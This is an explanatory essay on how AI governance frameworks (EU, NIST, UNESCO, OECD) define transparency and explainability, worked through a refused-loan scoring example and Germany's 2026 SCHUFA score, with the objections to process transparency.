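# Transparency and explainability in AI governance principles, and the objections to requiring transparency of processes

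## The two ideas, and one refused loan as an example

Governments, companies and professional bodies ask for transparency and explainability from artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the people who run them. Transparency means giving those with a stake in a system information about it, including how it was made and how it is used. Explainability is the ability to show, in terms a person can follow, how a system reached its output. Statements of AI principles often put the two under one heading, but they differ on whether explainability is part of transparency or a separate requirement. The underlying idea goes back at least to the 1970s, when automated consumer credit scoring spread.

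Credit is still a good place to see what the words cover. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan after a computer model has scored the application. The bank could disclose any of five things:

1. that a machine took part in the decision at all;
2. how the model came about: which past loans went into it, what tests it passed, who signed it off;
3. the scoring rule, meaning which facts count, how much each counts and what score is enough;
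4. the error rates over all applicants, that is, how often the model passes people who then fail to repay and how often it turns away people who would have repaid;
5. the reasons in this case.

A bank can make some of these disclosures without the others. If it says only that it used a model, the applicant doesn't learn why it refused the loan. It could publish error rates every quarter and keep the scoring rule secret, or publish the rule and never measure the errors. All five disclosures count as transparency in the broad sense. Explainability mostly concerns the reasons for the decision in a particular case, and the rule to the extent that a person can use it to work out those reasons.

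The development process is how the bank or its supplier designed, trained, tested and governed the model. The decision procedure is the series of steps, carried out by machines and people, that turns the facts of an application into a yes or a no. In the simplest case, the procedure is a formula and a cutoff. If a loan officer reviews every score near the cutoff, that review is also part of the procedure. Process transparency means disclosing the development process, the decision procedure or both. It matters which, because a bank may well disclose one without the other.

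Output and outcome are also different. The output is what the model returns, here a number. The outcome is what then happens to the person, which might be a refusal, a loan at a worse rate, or a loan after all because the officer overrode the score. Outcome transparency can mean publishing measured results for thousands of applicants or telling one applicant the result. The applicant in this example already knows the result and wants to know what led to it.

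The developer is whoever builds the system, and the deployer is whoever uses it on cases. Here the deployer is the bank, which may have bought the model from someone else. The applicant is the affected person, someone about whom a system makes or informs a decision.

### The loan in numbers

The bank's rule, with money in thousands, is:

Score = 50 + 0.5 × income − debt − 10 × missed payments

The bank approves any score of 50 or more. The applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and two missed payments. Applicants have on average an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 0.5 missed payments.

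| | Applicant | Points | Average applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 50 | | 50 |
| Income | 30 | +15 | 40 | +20 |
| Debt | 12 | −12 | 10 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −20 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Score | | 33 | | 55 |

So the applicant falls 17 points short. The example is easy because each fact is worth a fixed number of points. A missed payment takes off 10 points for everyone, and applicants can redo the sum and notice if the bank has the wrong debt on file. With a rule like this, publishing the procedure comes close to explaining the decision, which may be one reason the two ideas so often appear together. But the procedure doesn't explain why a missed payment should take off 10 points and not 4. To find that out, the applicant would have to look into the development process.

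SCHUFA, the credit agency that holds data on about 68 million people in Germany, introduced a score based on this kind of rule in March 2026. The score runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA describes it as the sum of points from twelve criteria. One criterion covers payment defaults. SCHUFA's published scale gives 264 points to a person with no default on file and 100 to a person who has just settled one, rising to 135 a year after settlement and 152 after two years. Anyone with an unpaid default gets no score, and SCHUFA instead tells the enquiring company that the default exists. SCHUFA says people can work out their own score without statistical training because it reduced the number of criteria and simplified how they affect the score. Sources differ on the size of the reduction. PwC Legal's *Financial Services* says the twelve criteria replaced about 250 data points, while Hesse (2026), in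 *Neuer Schufa-Score*, gives around 100 earlier criteria.

People continued to ask for explanations even though the rule was public. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, draws on cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people's ratings had fallen from "excellent" to "acceptable" with no change in their finances that they could see, and they could not find out which factors were responsible. Some who asked SCHUFA got general remarks about the method. One consumer with more than 300,000 euros in liquid funds and no debts felt wronged by a score of 695. The advice centres pass on their more striking cases, so, as vzbv warns, the paper does not show how common these problems are.

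Part of the difficulty is probably what these people were asking. The published points show how a new score was calculated, but not why it is lower than the old one. Explaining the drop would require the rules for both scores, and SCHUFA describes its older scores only by the types of data used, such as previous defaults and use of credit. The consumer with 300,000 euros doubts that the criteria measure creditworthiness, and showing how the score was calculated would not address that doubt.

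The public rule also does not cover every score in use, so an applicant may know it perfectly and still be refused under a different rule. Hesse relays findings by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that SCHUFA has offered lenders a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025, which they query about 300 times a week, and that some large customers can use a further pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. Companies are also switching to the new score gradually. By SCHUFA's own figures, around 25 percent of those that used its older industry scores had moved to the new one, and it expected about half of its customers to be using it by the end of 2026.

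### Why a real model may have no such rule

The standard account of why people cannot see how an algorithm works comes from the researcher Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) lists them as deliberate secrecy by a company or state, a lack of technical skill among the people looking, and the way machine learning itself works.

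A system can be secret without being complex. The loan formula has only three inputs, but if the bank keeps it secret, the applicant can see no more of it than if it had three million. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, classes COMPAS as this kind of case. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It is a fairly simple statistical model, and in Rost's view any reviewer with statistical training could assess its reasoning if the owner gave access. A claim of trade secrecy prevents this, and an order to disclose would remove that obstacle.

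When opacity comes from lack of skill, it depends on the reader as much as on the system. Suppose the bank publishes its rule as several hundred lines of program code. A programmer could work out the formula in an afternoon, but most applicants never would, and publishing more code would not help them. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposes better education in computational thinking, and independent experts who can advise the people affected by a decision.

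The third source is what makes AI a special case. In machine learning, nobody writes the rule down. A program adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until its predictions fit past cases, here past loans and whether the borrowers repaid. With a simple enough type of model, the result may still look like the loan formula. But a neural network passes the inputs through several layers, each of which mixes the results of the one before, so no input has a fixed effect on the score. A missed payment might take 4 points off one applicant's score and 18 off another's, depending on income, debt and everything else in the file. The statement "A missed payment takes off 10 points" is then false, rather than secret or technical, and so is any other statement of that form.

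The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with three inputs has three pairs that might interact, while a model with 250 has 31,125, not counting groups of three or more. Even if the bank published every weight, which would disclose the scoring rule about as fully as possible, its own engineers might still be unable to say why this applicant scored 33. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* uses denied credit as one example of this situation, in which people can see the inputs and the decision but often can't tell which parts of the input mattered. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this source of opacity "cognitive mismatch", after Burrell's contrast between optimization in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

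The second and third sources are not as distinct as they look in the list. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that some people are competent to understand a model in principle but cannot do so in practice, because it has too many weights to go through. This is a limit in the reader, but it is hardly illiteracy.

The third source, a model that has no short description, is also easy to overrate. Many decision systems use no neural network. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* mentions decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can retrace. SCHUFA's twelve criteria are a similar example from credit. When a lender replies that nobody can explain its model, it is worth finding out whether the lender will not show the model, the person asking could not read it, or it really has no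 short description. An order to disclose deals with the first case. In the last, the lender needs either a simpler model or a separate method for explaining individual decisions.

### Who wants the information, and what for

Disclosure also has to reach someone who can use it. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) note in *AI and transparency* that developers, users, regulators and the general public approach AI systems with different purposes and need different things from transparency. Four audiences matter most in the loan case.

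The applicant wants to know whether a model was involved, whether the bank had the facts right, what counted against the application, and whether there is anything to contest or change. Error rates over all applicants are of little use for this, because even if the model is right nine times in ten, the applicant does not know whether it was right in their case.

The deployer's staff, here the loan officer, have to decide how much weight to give the score, so they need to know what the model leaves out and for which kinds of applicant it performs poorly. An officer who knows that the formula ignores savings can ask about them, but one who sees only "33, refuse" can do little except pass the result on.

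A regulator cares less about one refusal than about whether the bank treats applicants lawfully as a group. To check this, it needs results broken down by type of applicant, records of how the developer tested the model, and sometimes the rule itself. Secrecy and lack of skill stop the applicant from examining the rule, but they need not stop a regulator, which can hire people to read code and can receive trade secrets under a duty of confidentiality.

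The public, along with the journalists and researchers acting for it, asks more generally whether banks should decide loans this way at all and who loses when they do. To answer these questions, the public needs to know that banks use such systems and how the systems affect people in aggregate. It has no claim to the applicant's file, and the applicant would object to sharing it.

Aula and Erkkilä also separate two aims of transparency, accountability and trust. Disclosure meant for accountability should equip someone to challenge the bank, so it has worked when bad decisions come to light. The same discovery may look like a failure if the aim is trust, because disclosure is then supposed to make people readier to accept the system. Aula and Erkkilä see a tension here, because those who want wider use of AI will weigh transparency rules against uptake. The tension seems real, and it is sharpest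 where the system deserves little trust. A bank with a poor model could win trust with a friendly, selective account of its scoring and do nothing for accountability.

### How common the demand is

The best-known measure of how widely organisations make these demands comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, most of them from after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, more than any other principle, and justice and fairness appeared in 68. No principle appeared in all of them. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom. The count covers the first wave of AI ethics documents and does not measure what share of organisations ask for transparency in 2026, or how many of them act on it.

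Jobin and colleagues also defined "transparency" broadly, to include explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing". A document that asked only for a notice that AI was in use and one that asked for the reasons behind every decision would each have added one to the 73, so the total doesn't show how many organisations wanted explanations.

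The documents differed a good deal on transparency. The suggested disclosures for developers and deployers included the use of AI, source code, the use of data, the evidence for using AI, its limitations, who is responsible for it and its possible impact. Most of the documents that gave a reason presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI; others cited legal reasons or the aim of fostering trust, and a few tied it to democracy. The proposals also seem to have depended on the issuer. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from companies. One guideline suggested making sure that AI fulfils public expectations instead of demanding that it be understandable. For the bank, that would mean less attention to the formula and more to whom it refuses and how often it is wrong.

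## How governance frameworks define transparency and explainability

AI governance frameworks differ on whether transparency includes explainability. The difference matters, for example, to a bank that promises to be transparent about its lending model and needs to know whether it has also promised to give reasons to the people it refuses. An expert group advising the European Commission made explainability a part of transparency, and EU lawmakers followed it. NIST, the American standards agency, treats them as separate properties. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, puts them into one principle and lets them overlap. There may be more than these three approaches, since other definitions exist. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define AI terms in their standard 22989 and have newer documents on transparency (12792) and explainability (TS 6254),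 and the Council of Europe has a convention on AI with an explanatory report.

To see what difference the wording makes, suppose the bank produces two documents. The first, a description of the model on the bank's website, lists the three facts that count (income, debt and missed payments), the past loans that the developer used, the tests the model went through and how often it is wrong. It doesn't include the points for each fact or anything about a particular applicant. In the second, a letter of reasons, the bank tells the applicant that the score was 33, that a loan needs 50, and that two missed payments took off 20 points. The letter contains nothing about tests, error rates or anyone else's application.

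### Explainability as a part of transparency

In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the fourth of which is transparency. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises it as requiring the data, the system and the business model to be transparent. The full requirement, as reproduced by PANELFIT, a European project on law and ethics in research, has three parts: traceability, explainability and communication.

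For traceability, the expert group wants records of the datasets, how people gathered and labelled the data, the algorithms, and the system's decisions. These records should make it possible to find out afterwards why a decision was wrong. If the bank has two missed payments on file and the applicant missed only one, the records should show where the extra one came from. But the group doesn't say under this heading who gets to read the records, so records that never leave the bank would seem to meet the requirement as worded. The group puts auditability, which lets someone assess the algorithms, data and design, under a different requirement, accountability.

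The expert group's definition of explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it. When a system significantly affects people's lives, they should be able to demand a timely explanation suited to their expertise, whether they are laypeople, regulators or researchers. The group also asks organisations to explain how far the system shapes their decisions, why it was designed as it was, and why they use it at all. A technical account can't answer that last question. Under this definition, a bank that bought a model because it was cheaper than employing more loan officers ought to be able to say so.

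What the applicant can demand is less clear. The group refers to explaining the system's "decision-making process", which a bank could take to mean how the model decides in general, not why it refused this person. The Commission is clearer in its summary, where it calls for explanations of AI systems "and their decisions".

Communication, the remaining part, means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and, where fundamental rights require it, letting them choose a human instead. It also means telling practitioners or end users what the system can and can't do, including how accurate it is. In a bank, the loan officer uses the score, so the applicant may have no claim to the error rates under this clause.

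Neither of the bank's two documents would be enough under this definition. The website description covers much of the communication but doesn't explain any decision, while the letter explains one decision but doesn't provide traceability. The definition is also slightly odd in that a bank that published all its records without explaining any of them would fall short on *transparency*, although most people would call such a bank transparent, even excessively so.

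EU lawmakers included a reduced form of this definition in Recital 27 of the 2024 AI Act. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain the reasons for a law and impose no duties by themselves. Recital 27 credits the definition to the expert group and describes the group's principles as non-binding. It defines transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability", makes people aware that they are dealing with AI, informs deployers of the systems' capabilities and limitations, and informs affected persons about their rights.

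The recital leaves out some of the 2019 text. The expert group wanted people to be able to demand an explanation, whereas under the recital the system only has to allow for one. The recital also omits the option of dealing with a human instead. Under the recital, deployers should be told about the system's capabilities and limitations, and affected people about their rights. If the bank bought its model, the developer should therefore describe it to the bank, and the bank should tell the applicant what rights they have. Nobody has to publish a description on a website. The letter of reasons would be a good example of explainability, but it would need another paragraph on what the applicant can do about the refusal. The Act's binding duties to document systems and to explain certain decisions are in its articles, so the recital matters mainly as guidance, including for the voluntary codes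 of conduct that lawmakers hoped to see.

### Transparency, explainability and interpretability as separate properties

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations that build or deploy AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, pairing transparency with accountability and putting explainability under a separate heading with interpretability.

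NIST's framework defines transparency as the extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs, whether or not they know they are interacting with it. This information ranges from design decisions and training data to the model's structure, its intended uses, and who decided to deploy it, when and how. The framework defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in light of the system's designed purpose. Transparency can answer what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what that means to the user.

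For the refused loan the answers might run as follows:

- What happened: the model took in an income of 30, a debt of 12 and two missed payments and returned 33, and the loan officer let the refusal stand.
- How: the formula turned those three figures into 33.
- Why: the missed payments pulled the score down, and the bank reads a low score as a sign that the applicant may not repay.

The letter of reasons mostly explains why a decision was made, so it falls under what NIST calls interpretability. Where interpretability is poor, NIST recommends describing why the system made a particular prediction or recommendation. Where explainability is poor, it recommends describing how the system functions, in a way that suits the reader's role, knowledge and skill. The EU expert group would have classified the letter under explainability. In machine learning, interpretability usually means how far a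 person can follow the model itself, so the loan formula is interpretable even without a letter. Two banks could both promise "explainability" in good faith, and one would give an applicant an account of the scoring method while the other gave reasons for the decision.

The website description is largely transparent in NIST's sense because it covers the data, the tests and the intended use. But it leaves out what happened in this applicant's case, and it hardly represents the mechanism without the points given for each fact. Publishing the formula would show "how" the decision was made.

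With a rule this simple, the answer to "how" nearly contains the answer to "why", because anyone who has the inputs and the formula can work out that the missed payments counted most against the applicant. This isn't true of a neural network. The bank could answer "what" completely by logging every input and output. It could also hand over the weights, which are a complete answer to "how" but one that nobody can read. It would still need a separate method to answer "why". A bank using such a model has good reason to keep separate terms for the three questions, because otherwise it might offer the log when the applicant wanted reasons.

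But separating transparency from explainability also makes it easier to leave one out. NIST expects organisations to trade the characteristics off against one another and notes that they rarely all apply in every setting. A bank could therefore decide that explainability matters less than transparency for its lending and still follow the framework. The expert group's definition includes explanation in transparency, so a bank that dropped explanation could no longer call itself transparent under it.

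NIST also assumes that people perceive negative risk because they can't make sense of a system's output or put it in context. This seems too narrow if it is meant to cover affected people. It fits an applicant who doesn't understand the number 33, but not the SCHUFA customer with 300,000 euros, who objected to the criteria.

These definitions come from version 1.0. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term American agencies' documents now apply even to ordinary systems. OCC (2026), a framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of national banks, uses it for credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The OCC framework's sixteen components include reporting and transparency, and documentation and auditability,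 but none has explainability in its title.

### One principle for both

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a single principle called "Transparency and explainability", in paragraphs 37 to 41. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021 and apply it voluntarily.

According to paragraph 37, liability law can't work without transparency, and a lack of it may keep people from effectively challenging a decision, which may infringe their right to a fair trial and an effective remedy. Under paragraph 38, people should know when an AI system has informed or made a decision, and they should be able to ask for explanatory information. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should also have access to the reasons and be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it.

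UNESCO's descriptions of transparency and explainability overlap. Transparency, in paragraph 39, aims to give each audience appropriate information so that people can understand how each stage of a system came about. It may also include insight into the factors behind a specific prediction or decision, which most people would call an explanation. It may extend to sharing code or datasets where there is a serious threat to human rights. Explainability, in paragraph 40, means "making intelligible and providing insight into the outcome of AI systems". It also covers the input, output and working of "each algorithmic building block", and what each block contributes to the outcome.

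Paragraph 40 links explainability to transparency even more closely. Unless the effect on the user is short-lived, easy to undo or otherwise minor, a meaningful explanation should accompany the decision "in order for the outcome to be considered transparent". This makes explanation a condition of transparency, much as in the EU guidelines, except in minor cases, where an outcome can be transparent without one.

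Whether a refused loan is serious enough is open to argument. Someone who wanted a sofa on credit can try another lender next week, but someone who loses a house because the mortgage didn't come through can't easily reverse that. Nobody has a right to a loan, but people have a right not to suffer discrimination, and without the reasons for a refusal it is hard to tell whether that right is at stake. On a generous reading, then, the applicant should get the letter and the name of someone at the bank who can change the result, not just the website description.

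The loan formula easily satisfies the clause about building blocks, because it has three blocks and each contributes a fixed number of points. For a large neural network, the clause, read literally, requires something that even the developer may be unable to provide, however good the letters are. UNESCO softens this requirement by asking that outcomes and the steps leading to them "aim to be" understandable and traceable, as appropriate to the context.

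| Definition | How the words relate | Does the website description make the bank transparent? | Does the letter of reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | Explainability is part of transparency | No, it explains no decision | No, it leaves out the records and the system's limits |
| Recital 27, EU AI Act | Explainability is part of transparency | No, it doesn't tell applicants their rights | No, unless other information goes with it |
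| NIST | Separate properties | To a large extent, but not about this case | Only a little, since it mainly serves interpretability |
| UNESCO | One principle, with overlap | Perhaps, if little is at stake | It supplies the reasons but not how the system came about |

All these definitions leave room for judgment about how much to disclose. Under the recital, traceability and explainability should be "appropriate". NIST calls for "appropriate levels of information", and UNESCO for a level appropriate to the context and impact. Some flexibility is sensible, because a regulator and an applicant don't need the same document. In practice, however, the organisation that holds the information is usually the first to judge what is appropriate.

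### Letting the discloser choose

Some scholars of European law and public accountability think policymakers have made a serious mistake by relying on explanation to provide transparency. Transparency is a metaphor of sight, they point out, and it used to mean that outsiders could look into an institution directly by reading its minutes, datasets and other documents. Looking inside a complex model doesn't bring understanding in the same way, so policymakers have turned to explanation, and the critics cite the EU expert group's definition as an example of this shift. But the holder of the information composes the explanation, so outsiders no longer choose where to look, and the material that could show whether the explanation is right stays hidden.

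The critics cite a precedent from outside AI. When the European Central Bank was under pressure to be more open, it argued in its annual reports that transparency meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, as well as releasing it. In the critics' view, this argument was also a way for the bank to resist giving access to raw information and to keep control of what people saw.

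The refused loan shows how this can happen without a false statement. The bank's letter gives the missed payments as the reason. The bank could just as truthfully have written that the applicant's income was too low, since an income of 64 instead of 30 would have raised the score to 50. Now suppose that both missed payments are errors in the bank's files. Without them the applicant would have scored 53 and got the loan. The letter about missed payments would alert the applicant to the mistake, but a letter about income would lead the applicant to look for a better-paid job, and the bank would never have to correct its records. An applicant who had the formula could quickly find what the letter about income omitted, but one who had only the letter couldn't.

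Whoever explains a complex model has more freedom to choose what to disclose, because different explanation methods can pick out different factors for the same decision. The model's developer often provides the explanation. Critics worry that these explanations make secrecy look respectable, because once a company has explained its model, a request to see the model itself seems unnecessary.

This is a strong argument against offering explanation in place of disclosure, but less clearly an argument against the definitions. The EU expert group asked for records as well as explanations, and UNESCO allows for the release of code and datasets in serious cases. However, the expert group's text doesn't give outsiders access to the records under the heading of transparency, and a bank could exploit that gap. NIST's separation of the words doesn't protect anyone by itself either, because a bank can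 choose what goes into a "transparency report" as freely as what goes into a letter.

The critics use "disclosure" to mean releasing the underlying material, namely the source code, the training data and the model. For the loan, that would include the formula, the records of past loans used to build it and the unedited test results. The description on the bank's website would not count, even though it covers the model rather than one decision, because somebody at the bank wrote it and chose what to leave out. The critics make the same complaint about the instructions and public register entries that EU law requires of developers.

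### What an affected person can use

The case for explanation is that most of this information is of little use to the applicant. The past loans are other people's, and the test results describe the average case. The formula helps only if the applicant can apply it to their own figures, which is easy here but hopeless with a large neural network. With a reason such as "two missed payments", the applicant can check their bank statements and, if the reason is wrong, take it to the member of staff whom UNESCO wants the bank to designate. The applicant can do this only if the reason is one that an ordinary person can understand.

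The critics grant that most citizens won't understand a system from disclosure alone. They rely on journalists, researchers, campaign groups and regulators to read the material for the public and report problems. These groups have exposed faults in automated systems, sometimes after having to reconstruct a secret model from the outside. But they look for patterns and work slowly. A newspaper that finds a fault in the bank's model next year may help thousands of later applicants, but it won't get this applicant's file reviewed before the house goes to another buyer. Journalists and campaigners also select what they pass on, so the public still gets a second-hand account, though from people with less reason to favour the bank.

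The critics use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to show what is at stake, but it supports both sides. The tax authorities relied on a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and families went bankrupt after wrongful accusations. People who tried to challenge the system were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs, and officials reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". Outsiders with access to the model might have noticed the pattern sooner. More basically, though, the families had no reason they could dispute, and publishing the source code would not have given them one.

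The affected person therefore needs an explanation first, but its value depends on whether somebody else, not necessarily the public, can check it. The critics want at least independent supervisory authorities to be able to see inside a system, but they also object to confidentiality rules that stop an authority from passing on what it finds. Checking the loan explanations would not be difficult. A regulator with the formula and the applicants' files could take a hundred refusal letters, redo the calculations, and see how often the bank had blamed income when the missed payments mattered more.

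## The wording of the OECD principle in 2019 and 2024

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019, a month after the European Commission's expert group presented its guidelines. This standard, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), contains five recommendations for governments and five principles for "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in a system's life from planning to retirement. Principle 1.3, "Transparency and explainability", applies in the loan example to both the developer of the model and the bank that uses it.

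In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised much of the remaining text in May 2024. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and the OECD expects them to do their best to carry it out. The principle alone therefore gives the refused applicant no claim against the bank. The OECD's blog post on the revision, *Evolving with innovation*, presents the non-binding status as an advantage because countries can adapt the principles to their own circumstances.

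All 38 OECD members adhere to the Recommendation. Eight other countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Singapore and Ukraine, had joined them by December 2023, and with the European Union there were 47 adherents in May 2024. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. According to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), it became one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, which would make the total 48 if the ten include the EU and 49 if they don't. The OECD's overview page still lists 47.

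### The two versions, clause by clause

Both versions of Principle 1.3 begin by stating that AI actors should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure and provide meaningful information that is appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. Four clauses then set out the purposes of this information. The table compares the 2019 wording with that of the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

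| Purpose | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Foster a general understanding of AI systems | The same, "including their capabilities and limitations" |
| Awareness | Make people aware that they are interacting with AI, including at work | Unchanged |
| Understanding a result | Enable affected people to understand the outcome | "Where feasible and useful", explain plainly which data sources or inputs and which "factors, processes and/or logic" produced the result, so that affected people can understand the output |
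| Challenging a result | Enable adversely affected people to challenge the outcome, based on plain information on the factors and the logic behind it | Provide information that enables adversely affected people to challenge the output |

The 2024 addition about capabilities and limitations is useful. In 2019 a bank could have satisfied the clause on general understanding with a leaflet explaining credit scoring. Now it should also tell people about its model's limitations, for instance that it ignores savings. The OECD doesn't mention error rates here, but it would be hard to describe a model's limitations honestly without saying how often it is wrong.

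The larger change is in who should receive plain information about how the system reached its result. The 2019 wording offered it to people who wanted to challenge a result that had gone against them. In 2024 the OECD moved it to the clause on understanding, which covers everyone affected, including people who benefited from the result, such as approved loan applicants. But the OECD also made the information conditional, and the principle no longer specifies what information someone needs to challenge a result.

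The 2024 list of what to explain is longer than the 2019 list. The sources of the data may be the most valuable addition for a loan applicant. If the two missed payments came from a credit agency's file and are an error, the applicant now knows where to complain. The term "processes" is vaguer. Since the principle refers to processes that led to a particular decision, the word most naturally means the decision procedure, including any review by a loan officer. It could be stretched to cover the model's training, which in a sense also led to the decision.

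The 2024 list is longer, but its "and/or" weakens it. The 2019 text called for both the factors and the logic, whereas under the 2024 text a bank that gives only the factors can argue that it has done enough.

The condition "where feasible and useful" matters most for complex models. A bank that uses a neural network can say that explaining the model's logic in plain terms is not feasible. The wording is less clear about who must find the information useful, but presumably it is the people affected, since the clause is meant to help them understand the output.

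### From "outcome" to "output"

The change from "outcome" to "output" often makes no difference. Since November 2023 the OECD has defined an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". If the bank's computer refuses loans without human involvement, the refusal is a decision by the system and therefore an output.

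If a loan officer decides instead, the output is only the score. The officer might refuse another applicant who scores 52, two points above the cutoff. Nothing is wrong with the output, so a right to challenge it does not help this applicant. The 2019 wording was more helpful because the applicant could at least argue that the refusal was the system's "outcome", although the bank might have answered that it was the officer's.

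The OECD probably wanted the principle to match its new definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition didn't contain the word "outputs", and in 2024 the OECD made the same replacement in its clause on traceability. The word "content", which the principle now lists beside predictions, recommendations and decisions, also comes from the new definition, where it makes clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI.

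The 2024 definition might also allow a bank with a very simple rule for loans to argue that Principle 1.3 doesn't apply to it. In 2019 an AI system was one that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans had set, and a formula with three inputs would easily qualify. Under the 2024 definition the system must "infer" how to generate its output, and it is doubtful that such a formula does, particularly if someone at the bank simply chose the points. Exempting this bank would be odd, because it could comply most easily. The argument is weaker if the developer used machine learning to derive the points from past loans.

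In 2024 the OECD also moved its clause on traceability from the principle on robustness, security and safety to the one on accountability. The clause says that AI actors should be able to trace datasets, processes and decisions throughout a system's life, so that they can analyse its outputs and respond to inquiries. It has never been part of Principle 1.3, whereas the EU expert group made traceability a part of transparency. Under the OECD's principles, a bank could keep excellent records and still fall short on transparency. The bank should be able to use those records to answer inquiries, but the OECD doesn't specify who may inquire.

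*The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) misreports two of these changes. It says that the OECD replaced "output" with "outcome", and that plain information on factors and logic, previously meant to help people understand a result, is now meant to help them challenge it. The official texts show the reverse in both cases.

### The reasons the OECD gave

The OECD (2024) explained the revision in a report to its Council, where member governments make decisions. Most national AI strategies and ethical frameworks listed transparency and explainability as key properties of trustworthy AI, but the OECD found that putting them into practice was complex. It concluded that Principle 1.3 remained relevant and could benefit from "some clarifications" of what information AI actors should provide about AI systems in general, what they should tell people affected by those systems,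 and what they should tell people negatively affected by the systems' outputs.

The OECD had found in its work on accountability that traceability and risk management matter for all the principles and at every phase of a system's life, so it concluded that they didn't belong under safety alone. This makes sense, because the applicant with two wrongly recorded missed payments needs the bank to trace the error, and few people would call that a safety problem.

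The report gives no reason for changing the wording to "output", adding the condition "where feasible and useful", or removing factors and logic from the clause on challenging a result. "Clarification" fairly describes the longer list and the words on capabilities and limitations, but not the clause on challenges, which is now less specific about the information than it was in 2019.

In feedback included in the report, some governments said they had found the principles hard to put into practice, mainly because they are so general, and several asked for more detailed guidance. A condition like "where feasible and useful" is unlikely to have helped them, since a regulator applying it must first decide what is feasible, what is useful and who has to prove it.

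### The published rationale and its list of costs

The OECD's rationale for the principle, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, reproduces the 2024 wording but still refers to the "outcome" throughout. It defines "transparency" and "explainability" separately, which the principle itself doesn't do.

According to the OECD's rationale, transparency first means disclosing that AI is in use, in proportion to the importance of the interaction. It also means enabling people to understand how a system is developed, trained, operated and deployed, so that consumers, for example, can make more informed choices. It also includes public debate, partly to "increase acceptance and trust". Explainability means enabling people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it.

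In the OECD's view, transparency does not in general extend to source code or proprietary datasets, because they may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome and may be trade secrets or other intellectual property. But complexity is no reason to withhold code from a regulator or researcher who can read it. The OECD's "in general" leaves room for exceptions, but its rationale lists none. UNESCO, by contrast, accepts that sharing code or datasets may be necessary where there is a serious threat to human rights.

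The OECD then lists what explainability may cost:

- Accuracy and performance may suffer, because a developer may have to reduce the variables to a set small enough for people to understand, which may work less well for complex problems.
- Privacy and security may suffer.
- Systems may become more complex and more expensive, which could put small and medium-sized firms at a disproportionate disadvantage.

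Together with trade secrecy, these are most of the usual objections to requiring transparency of processes, and the OECD raises them even though it recommends such transparency. It gives no figures, and it explains how the harm would come about only for accuracy. It also applies these objections to explainability for "some types of AI systems", not to telling people that a machine scored them. A bank could therefore accept all of them and still have no excuse for hiding its use of a model.

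Because of these costs the OECD offers several ways to explain an outcome, which AI actors "may consider". For the refused loan, they could look like this:

- The main factors: two missed payments took 20 points off the score.
- The determinant factors: without the missed payments the score would have been 53, enough for a loan.
- The data, logic or algorithm: the bank gives the applicant the three figures it used and the formula.
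- A comparison of similar-looking cases: someone with the same income and debt but no missed payments got a loan.

The OECD doesn't explain how a determinant factor differs from a main one, so the example uses one plausible reading, that a determinant factor is one that would have changed the result. Only the formula and the figures together let the applicant redo the sum. The comparison shows that the missed payments decided the result, but not how many points the applicant lost for each one. If the bank described the other customer in any detail, it might also disclose personal data, and the OECD reminds AI actors of their data protection obligations.

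The rationale partly clarifies what information the 2024 clause on challenging a result calls for. Like the 2019 text, it links plain information on the factors and the logic to the ability to challenge an outcome, though only "to the extent practicable". However, the rationale appears on a web page and is not part of the text that governments adopted.

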